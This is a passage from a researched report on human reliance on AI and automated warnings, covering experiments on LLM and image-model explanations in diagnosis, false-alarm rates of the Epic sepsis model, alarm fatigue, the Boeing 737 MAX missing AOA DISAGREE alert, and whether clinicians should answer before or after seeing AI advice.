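In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's actual computation, plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them achieve their goal. Shapley values and occlusion maps come from measurements of the model, so there is at least some reason to consider them faithful. A language model can write a plausible explanation of any answer, including another model's answer.

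The reasoning that a model writes before it answers falls in between. It can influence the answer, but it may not mention everything else that did, as the evidence on models' written reasoning showed. Users also may not see the original reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead.

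Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of text in an online experiment with five groups of 25 people. The participants had finished high school and judged AI answers to eight science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve themselves. Four of the answers were correct.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
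| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, but the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers only. People did best on wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, but with about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, a seven-point gap could easily be chance.

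In 83% of cases, participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the AI's own reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided argument after the AI had answered. People's sense that they understand an AI is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation is faithful.

An unfaithful explanation can still help if it contains a claim the user can check. If the text says a mole has an irregular border, a dermatologist can look at the border, whether or not it influenced the model.

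### Skin diagnoses by lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of assistance. Participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images or a written explanation. An image classifier made the predictions, and GPT-4V, a separate language model that can process images, wrote the explanations.

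In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right on ten of the 12. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they saw the AI's output.

| Assistance | All cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
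| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The types of explanation that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, and none worked as a warning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports that written explanations produced gains of about 13% when the AI was right and losses of about 21% when it was wrong.

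Written explanations helped overall because the AI was right in 83% of cases. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a worse AI, the explanations would hurt overall if it was right in fewer than about 58% of cases.

One of the preprint's examples shows why lay people had trouble with the text. The classifier had mistaken an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and the explanation given was that the mole's two halves did not match. The mole was somewhat asymmetric, and asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a reader without medical training could confirm the observation and still be misled about what it meant.

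The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: naming the skin disease in a photograph from hundreds of possibilities. They could list three diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw only the AI's prediction and by 17.7 points when they also saw a written explanation. The difference between these gains was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that adding the explanation made physicians less accurate.

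The written explanations did improve the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. This could be valuable in a clinic where doctors use their own confidence to decide when to ask for a second opinion.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors, because the physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since physicians who are right about one case in nine have few correct answers to lose. They also made limited use of good advice. Across all kinds of assistance, the AI was right in about 79% of cases, but the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only about 33%. Many seem to have listed the AI's suggestion second or third, since the share with the right diagnosis among their three rose from 16% to about 60%.

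A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task supports the conclusion somewhat better. The students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes lead author Orson Xu, who suggests that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion.

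Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of order by having half of the participants answer before seeing the AI's output and the other half see it first. The preprint's abstract reports that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when it was wrong, but the detailed results show no difference in overall final accuracy between the two orders. The order did affect the share of "deferential" participants, who gave right answers only when the AI was right. Among physicians with written explanations, this share was 19 points higher when the AI came first. Columbia DBMI likewise reports particularly strong deference among physicians who saw the text first.

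The definition of deference is crude, though, because each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time, and could then count as deferential. The result supports having physicians commit to a diagnosis first, but it does not show how many more errors they would catch.

### Step-by-step explanations in radiology

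Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported better results in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (April 2026). They gave 101 American radiologists, averaging 13.6 years' experience, 20 difficult cases each. Each case had a short description and at least one scan, and participants typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a standard answer with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis.

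| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 5.0 points |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first, 80% for any | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step explanations was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think the explanations helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's mistakes. But the radiologists who saw the explanations also received better advice, because asking GPT-4 for them changed some of its diagnoses.

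Radiologists given step-by-step answers were 7.2 points more accurate than those given standard answers. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases in one format and 15 in the other. One more correct diagnosis could by itself raise radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 points. The remaining 2 points or so are well within the margin of error, since the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

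The researchers tested this in two ways. The step-by-step format still did better in a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. They also compared the formats using only cases where all three were equally right or equally wrong. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the standard answer, and the step-by-step format had no significant benefit. The second test excludes some cases where AI support made the most difference, so it can't rule out a benefit.

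When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists' answers matched its diagnosis 30.6% of the time in the standard group and 30.4% in the step-by-step group, so the longer text did not help them reject more errors. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists with step-by-step explanations followed it in 91% to 94% of cases, compared with 81% to 90% for standard answers. These figures are imprecise because they come from different sets of cases and GPT-4 made only four errors in the step-by-step format, but they suggest that the explanations mainly helped radiologists accept right answers.

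The list of five diagnoses did much worse. Radiologists followed its first diagnosis in 80% of cases where both that diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list makes people feel that all the possibilities are covered. The wording may also have contributed. In the example they print, the list gives reasons for the first diagnosis and against the other four. All of these reasons favor the first diagnosis, whereas the text in Palod and colleagues' experiment gave reasons both for and against the AI's answer.

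The step-by-step example has a similar weakness. It gives the diagnosis before the supporting findings, so the findings may be a justification for an answer the model had already chosen. A radiologist can still compare them with the scan.

### Biased models and added confidence

An explanation can show an obvious fault and still not help the user. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 *JAMA* study in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants assessed written cases of acute respiratory failure. The researchers showed them predictions from ordinary and deliberately biased models. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays. For the biased models, these maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

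Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary models raised it by 2.9 points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The study is a few years old, and its image models are not comparable to current language models. Its result still matters because trained clinicians did not use a clue that was on the screen. They may not have understood that a highlighted bone was a reason to distrust the prediction.

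More recent results with medical specialists are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction. Adding heat maps brought it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7%. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average does not show whether they caught more of the AI's errors or accepted more of its right answers.

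Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. They had 27 master's students solve visual puzzles first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing a heat map or written explanation.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

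The AI's answer made students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate.

Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, found that explanations helped people catch errors, though more than half of the errors remained. In their study, 80 students answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI that was right on six of ten questions. Students were right 72.5% of the time when they saw written explanations from a language model, compared with 48.5% when they saw the answer alone. With explanations, they corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% without, and also accepted more of its right answers.

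The type of task may explain the difference. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text. A visual puzzle has to be put into words first, and a lay person cannot tell from a photograph of a mole what an irregular border implies. However, the AI models also differed between Cohen and colleagues' experiments, so the task may not be the only reason.

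### Evidence the reader can check

If people catch errors by checking, showing them evidence may be better than explaining the answer. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested this by linking a chatbot's claims about data to the analysis steps behind them. In online experiments, participants rated correct claims as more accurate with these links than with no explanation, and appeared to rate incorrect claims as less accurate. Showing the program code instead did not lower the ratings of incorrect claims as much, presumably because the steps were easier to read.

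Sources can also make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model. They also rated whether the cited sources supported the model's answers. When they judged that at least one source did, they switched to correct advice more often (77% of cases, compared with 34% when none did) but resisted wrong advice less often (35%, compared with 92%).

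Physicians may have judged a source more favourably when they already found the answer convincing, so the source did not necessarily cause the whole change. But the result shows the limit of checking citations. A genuine article can support a general statement that does not apply to this patient, or a conclusion that other articles contradict. A doctor who confirms that the source exists and matches the model's claim may not check for either problem.

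### Explaining the doubt instead of the answer

Ward managers who saw uncertainty bands wanted to know what to do about the uncertainty. Users could work that out from an explanation of its source. For example, if a system shows that its output is uncertain because two documents give different dates for an operation, a lawyer can look up the date.

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) presents CLUE, a method that finds passages in a claim and its evidence that agree or conflict, then has the language model explain how they affect its certainty. On two sets of fact-checking claims, these explanations reflected the model's uncertainty more faithfully than those from ordinary prompting, and people rated them more helpful.

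In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations improve decisions. They showed 208 lay participants eight claims with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two documents that participants could open on the same screen. One group also got explanations of the uncertainty, another got explanations of the verdict, and a third got neither. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

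| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

Participants who saw explanations of the uncertainty used both wrong and right verdicts the least, but none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. All groups saw the certainty percentage, so the experiment tested only what an explanation adds to that number.

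The explanations may also have been too hard to follow. For a claim that windmills never repay the energy used to build them, the AI answered "false" with 31% certainty. The explanation listed matching phrases, such as "expended to" and "invested in building", as reasons for lower certainty. These phrases may have affected the model, but they do not help a reader decide whether the claim is true. A more useful explanation would identify a disagreement that the reader can resolve.

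Participants relied mainly on the documents. Almost two thirds opened both for every claim, far more than usually follow links to outside websites. It probably helped that the documents were easy to open and that participants had up to five minutes per claim and little else to do. Explanations reduced this checking. Without them, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had them. Warren and colleagues did not find that this led to more errors, but in a busy office, people could easily read a good summary instead of the evidence.

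### What explanations add for the person checking

Explainability research gives developers ways to investigate models, especially when they can compare many right and wrong outputs. It gives professionals something more modest: a list of findings, factors or passages to check against what they know. This helps most when they have the expertise and time to check, and when the explanation contains claims that would be visibly false or irrelevant if the output were wrong. (Monitors that read a model's internal activity have a different purpose, since they can raise an alert without explaining the answer.)

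Explanations do not reliably show users when a system is wrong. In the used-car experiment, written explanations raised the share of right decisions, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with them (37.7% of cases) than without them (40.0%). Mishra and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that found explanations added no benefit over predictions alone. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites research suggesting that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. That tendency would explain many of the results above, but not those for the logic questions, where students also became better at rejecting wrong answers.

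An explanation may still be worth showing alongside a confidence score, because a model can be confidently wrong for a reason that an expert recognises. A hospital can test this by showing two groups of doctors the same AI outputs on past cases, with explanations for only one group, and asking both how likely each output is to be right. If explanations raise the doctors' estimates for right and wrong outputs alike but leave the AUROC of those estimates unchanged, they make the AI more persuasive without helping doctors catch its errors.

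## Warnings and alarms that people notice

A doctor who opens a patient's record can read the confidence score or explanation in it, but a nurse busy with eight other patients will not see either. A warning has to reach people who are not looking at the record. To turn a continuous risk score into a warning, a hospital chooses a threshold, a message, where the message appears, and whether it interrupts staff or is visible only when they check for it.

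A model might score every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, with an alert threshold of 25. Above that threshold, the software could open a window that the doctor has to close before doing anything else, page a nurse, or colour the patient's name in the ward list. The window is hard to miss but takes up the doctor's time at every false alarm. The colour takes almost no time but is easy to overlook, like other passive displays. Lowering the threshold catches more patients with sepsis but raises more false alarms.

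### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 2% of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The alarm has a sensitivity of 80%, so it catches 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis. Its specificity is 90%, so it also goes off for 98 of the 980 patients without sepsis. Only 16 of the 114 alarms are right, about one in seven. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

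The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients when one or more of these figures change.

| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 2% | 60% | 96% | 12 | 39 | 23% |
| 2% | 80% | 98.4% | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 80 | 90 | 47% |

The same alarm is right about half the time on a ward where 10% of patients develop sepsis. A hospital therefore can't use sensitivity and specificity alone to predict how often its staff will respond to a false alarm. It can't use the AUROC either, because the AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence.

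An alarm that is right one time in seven can still be useful. A patient with an alarm has a 14% chance of sepsis, compared with 2% for patients overall and about 0.5% for those without an alarm. Whether the alarms are worth the interruption depends on how long staff need to check each patient. At one minute each, the 114 alarms take less than two hours. At ten minutes each, they take 19 hours, or about 70 minutes for each flagged patient who has sepsis, and staff would have noticed some of those patients anyway.

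### The Epic sepsis model

The best-studied example is the Epic sepsis model mentioned earlier. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the original version on 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of them. The AUROC was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the findings, and part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which don't show precisely when the illness began.

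Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, with thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The AUROC was 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. The share of alarms that were correct (the PPV) was 7% to 14% for the old version and 13% to 26% for the new one. The new version is better, but most of its alarms are still false. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

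Two other evaluations ran the new version without showing staff its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry et al., 2026) tested a locally trained model at nine hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas et al., 2026) tested the model without local training at three hospitals, using the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The results are close to those in the invented example above.

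| Evaluation | Visits with sepsis | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 1.8% to 6.4% | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2.9% | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 3.3% | 62% | 14.5% |

These figures count each hospital visit once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and can raise an alarm for the same patient many times. Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they counted by visit. When they checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. A hospital that buys the model because one alert in seven is right may therefore find that a much smaller share of the alerts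 its nurses receive are right.

The overall AUROC also includes many easy cases. In Dutta and colleagues' evaluation, 68% of visits were emergency department visits that ended without admission to that hospital, and very few of those patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, among whom those with and without sepsis are harder to tell apart.

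An alert also helps little if the doctor already suspects sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC was again 0.75. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they compared the model with the first sign that staff suspected sepsis. Among the cases it caught, the model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the staff, depending on the health system. None of the three evaluations measured whether the alerts reduced deaths.

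### Overrides and alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to warnings after many false or useless ones. Researchers often measure it by how frequently staff override alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a review, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, so doctors also miss alerts that could have prevented harm.

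A high override rate does not prove that this has happened. In the sepsis example, 98 of the 114 alarms were false, so a doctor who judged every alarm correctly would override 86% of them. A doctor who overrides 87% might be dismissing the 98 false alarms and one true one, or might be closing windows without reading them and dismissing about 14 of the 16 true alarms. To tell which, a hospital has to find out what happened to the patients whose alarms staff overrode.

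Recent studies of single alerts show how much the override rate depends on the situation. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about painkillers that some patients break down slowly for genetic reasons. Clinicians overrode 37% of them, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of growing fatigue. Of the 882 overrides, 845 were for patients who had already had such a painkiller. For everyone else, clinicians overrode about 4% of the alerts. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug could have it again, in which case the overrides were deliberate, though not necessarily correct.

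Users may also override an alert because they want to check something before acting on it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, primary care doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of those cases, the reason they selected was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible next steps, but the figures don't show how many doctors took them.

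Some evidence suggests that the number of alerts itself affects how people respond to them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. According to the review, this is weak evidence of cause because the study collected data at a single point in time and relied partly on the nurses' own reports. Wards with more alerts may also have sicker patients and less time for each of them.

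### Fewer and more useful alerts

The simplest remedy is to remove alerts that rarely matter. The review of drug safety software describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre replaced the system with a more selective one, which produced 75% fewer alerts and which doctors accepted more readily. This is a single before-and-after report, and it doesn't include a count of the important warnings that were also removed.

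Graded alerts keep the weaker warnings but make them less intrusive. Suppose the 30 highest-scoring of the 114 sepsis alarms include 10 of the 16 true ones. The hospital could page a doctor for these 30, a third of which are right, and put the other 84 on a list for a nurse to review during rounds. The doctor would get about a quarter of the interruptions, but six patients with sepsis would wait until the nurse reached them. Wong and colleagues suggest a similar system, with a watchlist for patients at risk and bedside checks by nurses to sort true alarms from false ones. The review of nurses' alert load reports that graded alerts have proved feasible, but in studies at single sites.

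Muting repeat alerts is also common. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silences further alerts about a patient for eight hours. It greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the remaining ones were no more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same rule lowered the AUROC of the hourly predictions from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, which then silences alerts closer to the onset of illness. Part of the drop may come from the counting method, since a doctor alerted at noon has been warned even if the software stays silent at three. Still, a fixed period of silence is risky for a condition that can worsen within hours. A safer rule might allow a new alert if the score has risen sharply since the last one, though the hospital would have to test this too.

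Even an accurate alert is useless if it reaches someone who cannot act on it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists examples from hospital software. One alert about unverified medication lists appeared when doctors opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Another alerted nurses to patients at risk of suicide but offered no action within the alert, and an old diagnosis of depression unrelated to the admission could trigger it. In the blood pressure study, some doctors who overrode the alert commented that the matter was another physician's responsibility. These faults are easy to correct because the hospital only has to change who gets the message and when.

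A sepsis alert that avoids these problems might give the reasons (a temperature of 38.9 °C and falling blood pressure) and state that about one in seven such alerts is right. It might also offer buttons to order a lactate test, or to record that treatment has already started or that the patient does not have sepsis. The buttons save time and let the hospital see why staff override the alert. Staff need the one-in-seven figure because Epic's score is not a probability. It is less certain that stating the reasons improves decisions, because experiments on explanations have had mixed results.

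Hospitals need to measure more than alert overrides. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends tracking how many alerts each staff group receives, whether they can act on them, how quickly they respond, why they override them and what happens to patients afterwards.

### The missing alert on the Boeing 737 MAX

Systems can endanger people by failing to show a warning, as well as by showing too many. The best-documented case of a missing warning involves ordinary aircraft software, not AI. The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors, one on each side, that measure the angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the message "AOA DISAGREE" should appear on the pilots' main displays.

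Boeing intended this alert to be standard on every MAX. According to the final report of the US House Transportation Committee, a supplier changed the software in July 2015 to correct a different display fault. The change made the alert depend on an optional dial that shows the angle of attack. Boeing tested the change and accepted it without noticing this effect. Airlines had ordered the dial for fewer than 20% of the aircraft, so the alert did not work on the rest.

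Boeing discovered the fault in August 2017, three months after airlines began flying the MAX. An internal review concluded that the fault did not affect safety, and Boeing postponed the correction until a software update planned for 2020. One employee argued that pilots needed a bulletin about what they might be missing. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A manual Boeing gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as working. When a Lion Air MAX crashed on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board, about 200 aircraft were flying without a working alert. Boeing informed the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), only after the crash.

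A pilot who had read the manual could reasonably take the missing message to mean that the two sensors agreed. A radiologist who gets no prompt from the German safety net is in a similar position.

On the Lion Air aircraft, the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 21 degrees. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found that mechanics had installed a faulty replacement sensor the day before the crash. On the next flight, its wrong readings repeatedly activated MCAS, software that pushes the aircraft's nose down when the angle of attack seems too high. The crew eventually cut power to the motor that MCAS controlled and landed safely. They reported several faults, but not the disagreement between the sensors, because the aircraft could not display the alert for it. According to KNKT, only the maintenance procedure for that alert would have fixed the problem. The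 aircraft took off the next morning with the same faulty sensor and crashed.

The main fault was that MCAS relied on one sensor. The missing alert did not cause the crash by itself, and it is uncertain whether the alert would have saved the last flight. The pilots already had warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a stall warning device was shaking the captain's control column. KNKT concluded that the many alerts obscured the problem. One more message might have helped the pilots identify the cause, or it might have added to the confusion. The case for the alert is stronger on the ground, where mechanics would have had a night to act on it.

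### Showing that a system has failed

The redesigned MAX depends less on pilots noticing a message. According to a review by the FAA (2022), the new software compares the two sensors' readings and, if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. A light marked "SPEED TRIM FAIL" then stays on until the flight ends, and the aircraft records the fault for maintenance. Pilots don't have to do anything in response. They can cancel the general caution light that comes on at the same time, but not the SPEED TRIM FAIL light. The AOA DISAGREE alert now works on every aircraft, with or without the dial.

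This combines a fail-safe default, which puts the system into a safe state without waiting for a person, with an indicator of degraded operation, which shows that a function is no longer available. The default matters because people are slow to understand an unfamiliar failure. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but KNKT found that the crew on the flight before the crash needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise what was wrong. The FAA therefore required that safe flight after such a failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

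Failure indicators need thresholds too, and can raise false alarms. Boeing set the threshold at 5.5 degrees because the sensors normally differ a little in flight. During test flights of the new software, a different warning light came on because the two flight computers were using slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software again. The FAA also describes a new message that appears if the display computers have different software versions, a fault that pilots could hardly detect themselves.

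Hospital software needs similar indicators. Epic's newer sepsis model needs a blood count to give accurate scores in a patient's first hour. At the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases began in that period, before the model had a reliable score. Staff may take a blank score as reassurance, as with the mammograms that an AI tool could not score. A message such as "No score yet: blood count missing" would help to prevent this. If the laboratory feed breaks down, the screen should remove the old scores, show the time of the last update and display an instruction for nurses to screen patients by hand.

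Switching a system off is a safe default only if people can manage without it. Pilots can fly the 737 MAX without MCAS. But a ward that stopped screening patients by hand when it installed the model may no longer have the staff or the practice to start again at night. Bainbridge described this loss of skill in automated plants. To keep manual screening as a fallback, the ward has to rehearse it.

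### Incentives to stay silent, and to warn too much

Providers may have commercial reasons to avoid visible warnings. A product that often shows warnings of uncertainty can look worse in a demonstration than an equally accurate one that doesn't. A warning about a fault can lead customers to demand repairs or training, and a written record that the provider knew of the fault could be used against it in court.

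The House Transportation Committee documented strong commercial pressure at Boeing over pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the previous 737. Avoiding extra simulator training was a design objective. KNKT found that neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS. None of this shows that Boeing kept quiet about the alert for money, and its chief engineer for commercial aircraft told the committee that he was not sure why the company had not informed its customers.

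Liability can also lead to too many warnings. In the sepsis example, the 98 false alarms take up the hospital staff's time, not the provider's. If a patient's sepsis is missed, this may lead to a lawsuit, in which the provider would like to show that its software raised an alarm and the doctor ignored it. A provider that sets the threshold with this in mind will set it too low. Because its staff deal with the false alarms, the hospital is in a better position to choose the threshold, provided it also counts the cases that the alarm misses.

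Those who oppose more warnings reply that each one takes attention away from the others. The override rates and the confusion in the Lion Air cockpit support this view. A Boeing employee used a version of the argument in 2017, advising against an operations bulletin on the grounds that the missing alert was not a safety issue and pilots had no procedure to follow. The employee recommended a routine notice to airlines instead, but Boeing failed to send it.

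There is good reason to limit interruptions, but it does not justify hiding a known fault from customers. A letter telling airlines that the alert did not work would have let them correct their manuals without adding any lights or sounds to the cockpit. Mechanics would also have known that a missing message was no evidence that the sensors agreed. Similarly, a provider can tell a hospital, without sending nurses another alarm, that its sepsis model gives no reliable score in the first hour.

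## The order of work and the authority to overrule

An AI mark on a brain scan influences where the radiologist searches if it appears before the first look. If it appears after that look but before the report goes out, it is a reason to look again. Once the report has gone out, the mark may be useful mainly in legal disputes. Its effect also depends on whether the radiologist can dismiss it freely or has to justify doing so. The table lists the main arrangements.

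| Arrangement | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The person sees the AI's output, then decides | The output shapes what the person looks for |
| Person first | The person records an answer, then sees the output and may revise | It takes longer, and people may cling to their first answer |
| AI on request | The person chooses whether to consult the AI | People who are confidently wrong may not ask |
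| Forced pause | The person has to wait or think before accepting the output | It costs time and annoys users |
| Independent judgements | The person and the AI answer separately, and a rule combines the answers | Disagreements often need a second person |

### Who goes first

Having the person answer first should protect against wrong advice, because the AI can't influence that answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared answering first with using the AI first. They gave written cases and a customised version of GPT-4 to 70 American doctors, nearly all internal medicine specialists. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who used the AI first scored 85%. The three-point difference could be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored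 significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

This does not show that seeing the AI's advice first is safer. The model scored 87% by itself, so following it usually led to the right answer, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, order made no difference to overall accuracy either.

The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% when it had not. This happened even though the model had explicit instructions to analyse the case before considering the doctor's input, according to *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 preprint of the study. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation. Developers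 can prevent this by running the model on the case alone and showing the result only after the doctor has answered.

Answering first took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631. Without the six doctors who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

### Consulting the AI on request

Letting professionals decide when to consult an AI does not protect them from bad answers, even though it seems to leave them in control. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted serious errors into the other group's.

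*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average diagnostic score of 84.9% with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones. No group worked without AI, so the gap combines the help from good suggestions with the harm from bad ones. The trial did not compare optional advice with advice that appears automatically, but it does show that trained doctors who can choose whether to ask the AI are still vulnerable to its wrong answers. People tend to ask when they are unsure, which is also when they are least able to judge the reply.

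### When outcomes contradict the AI

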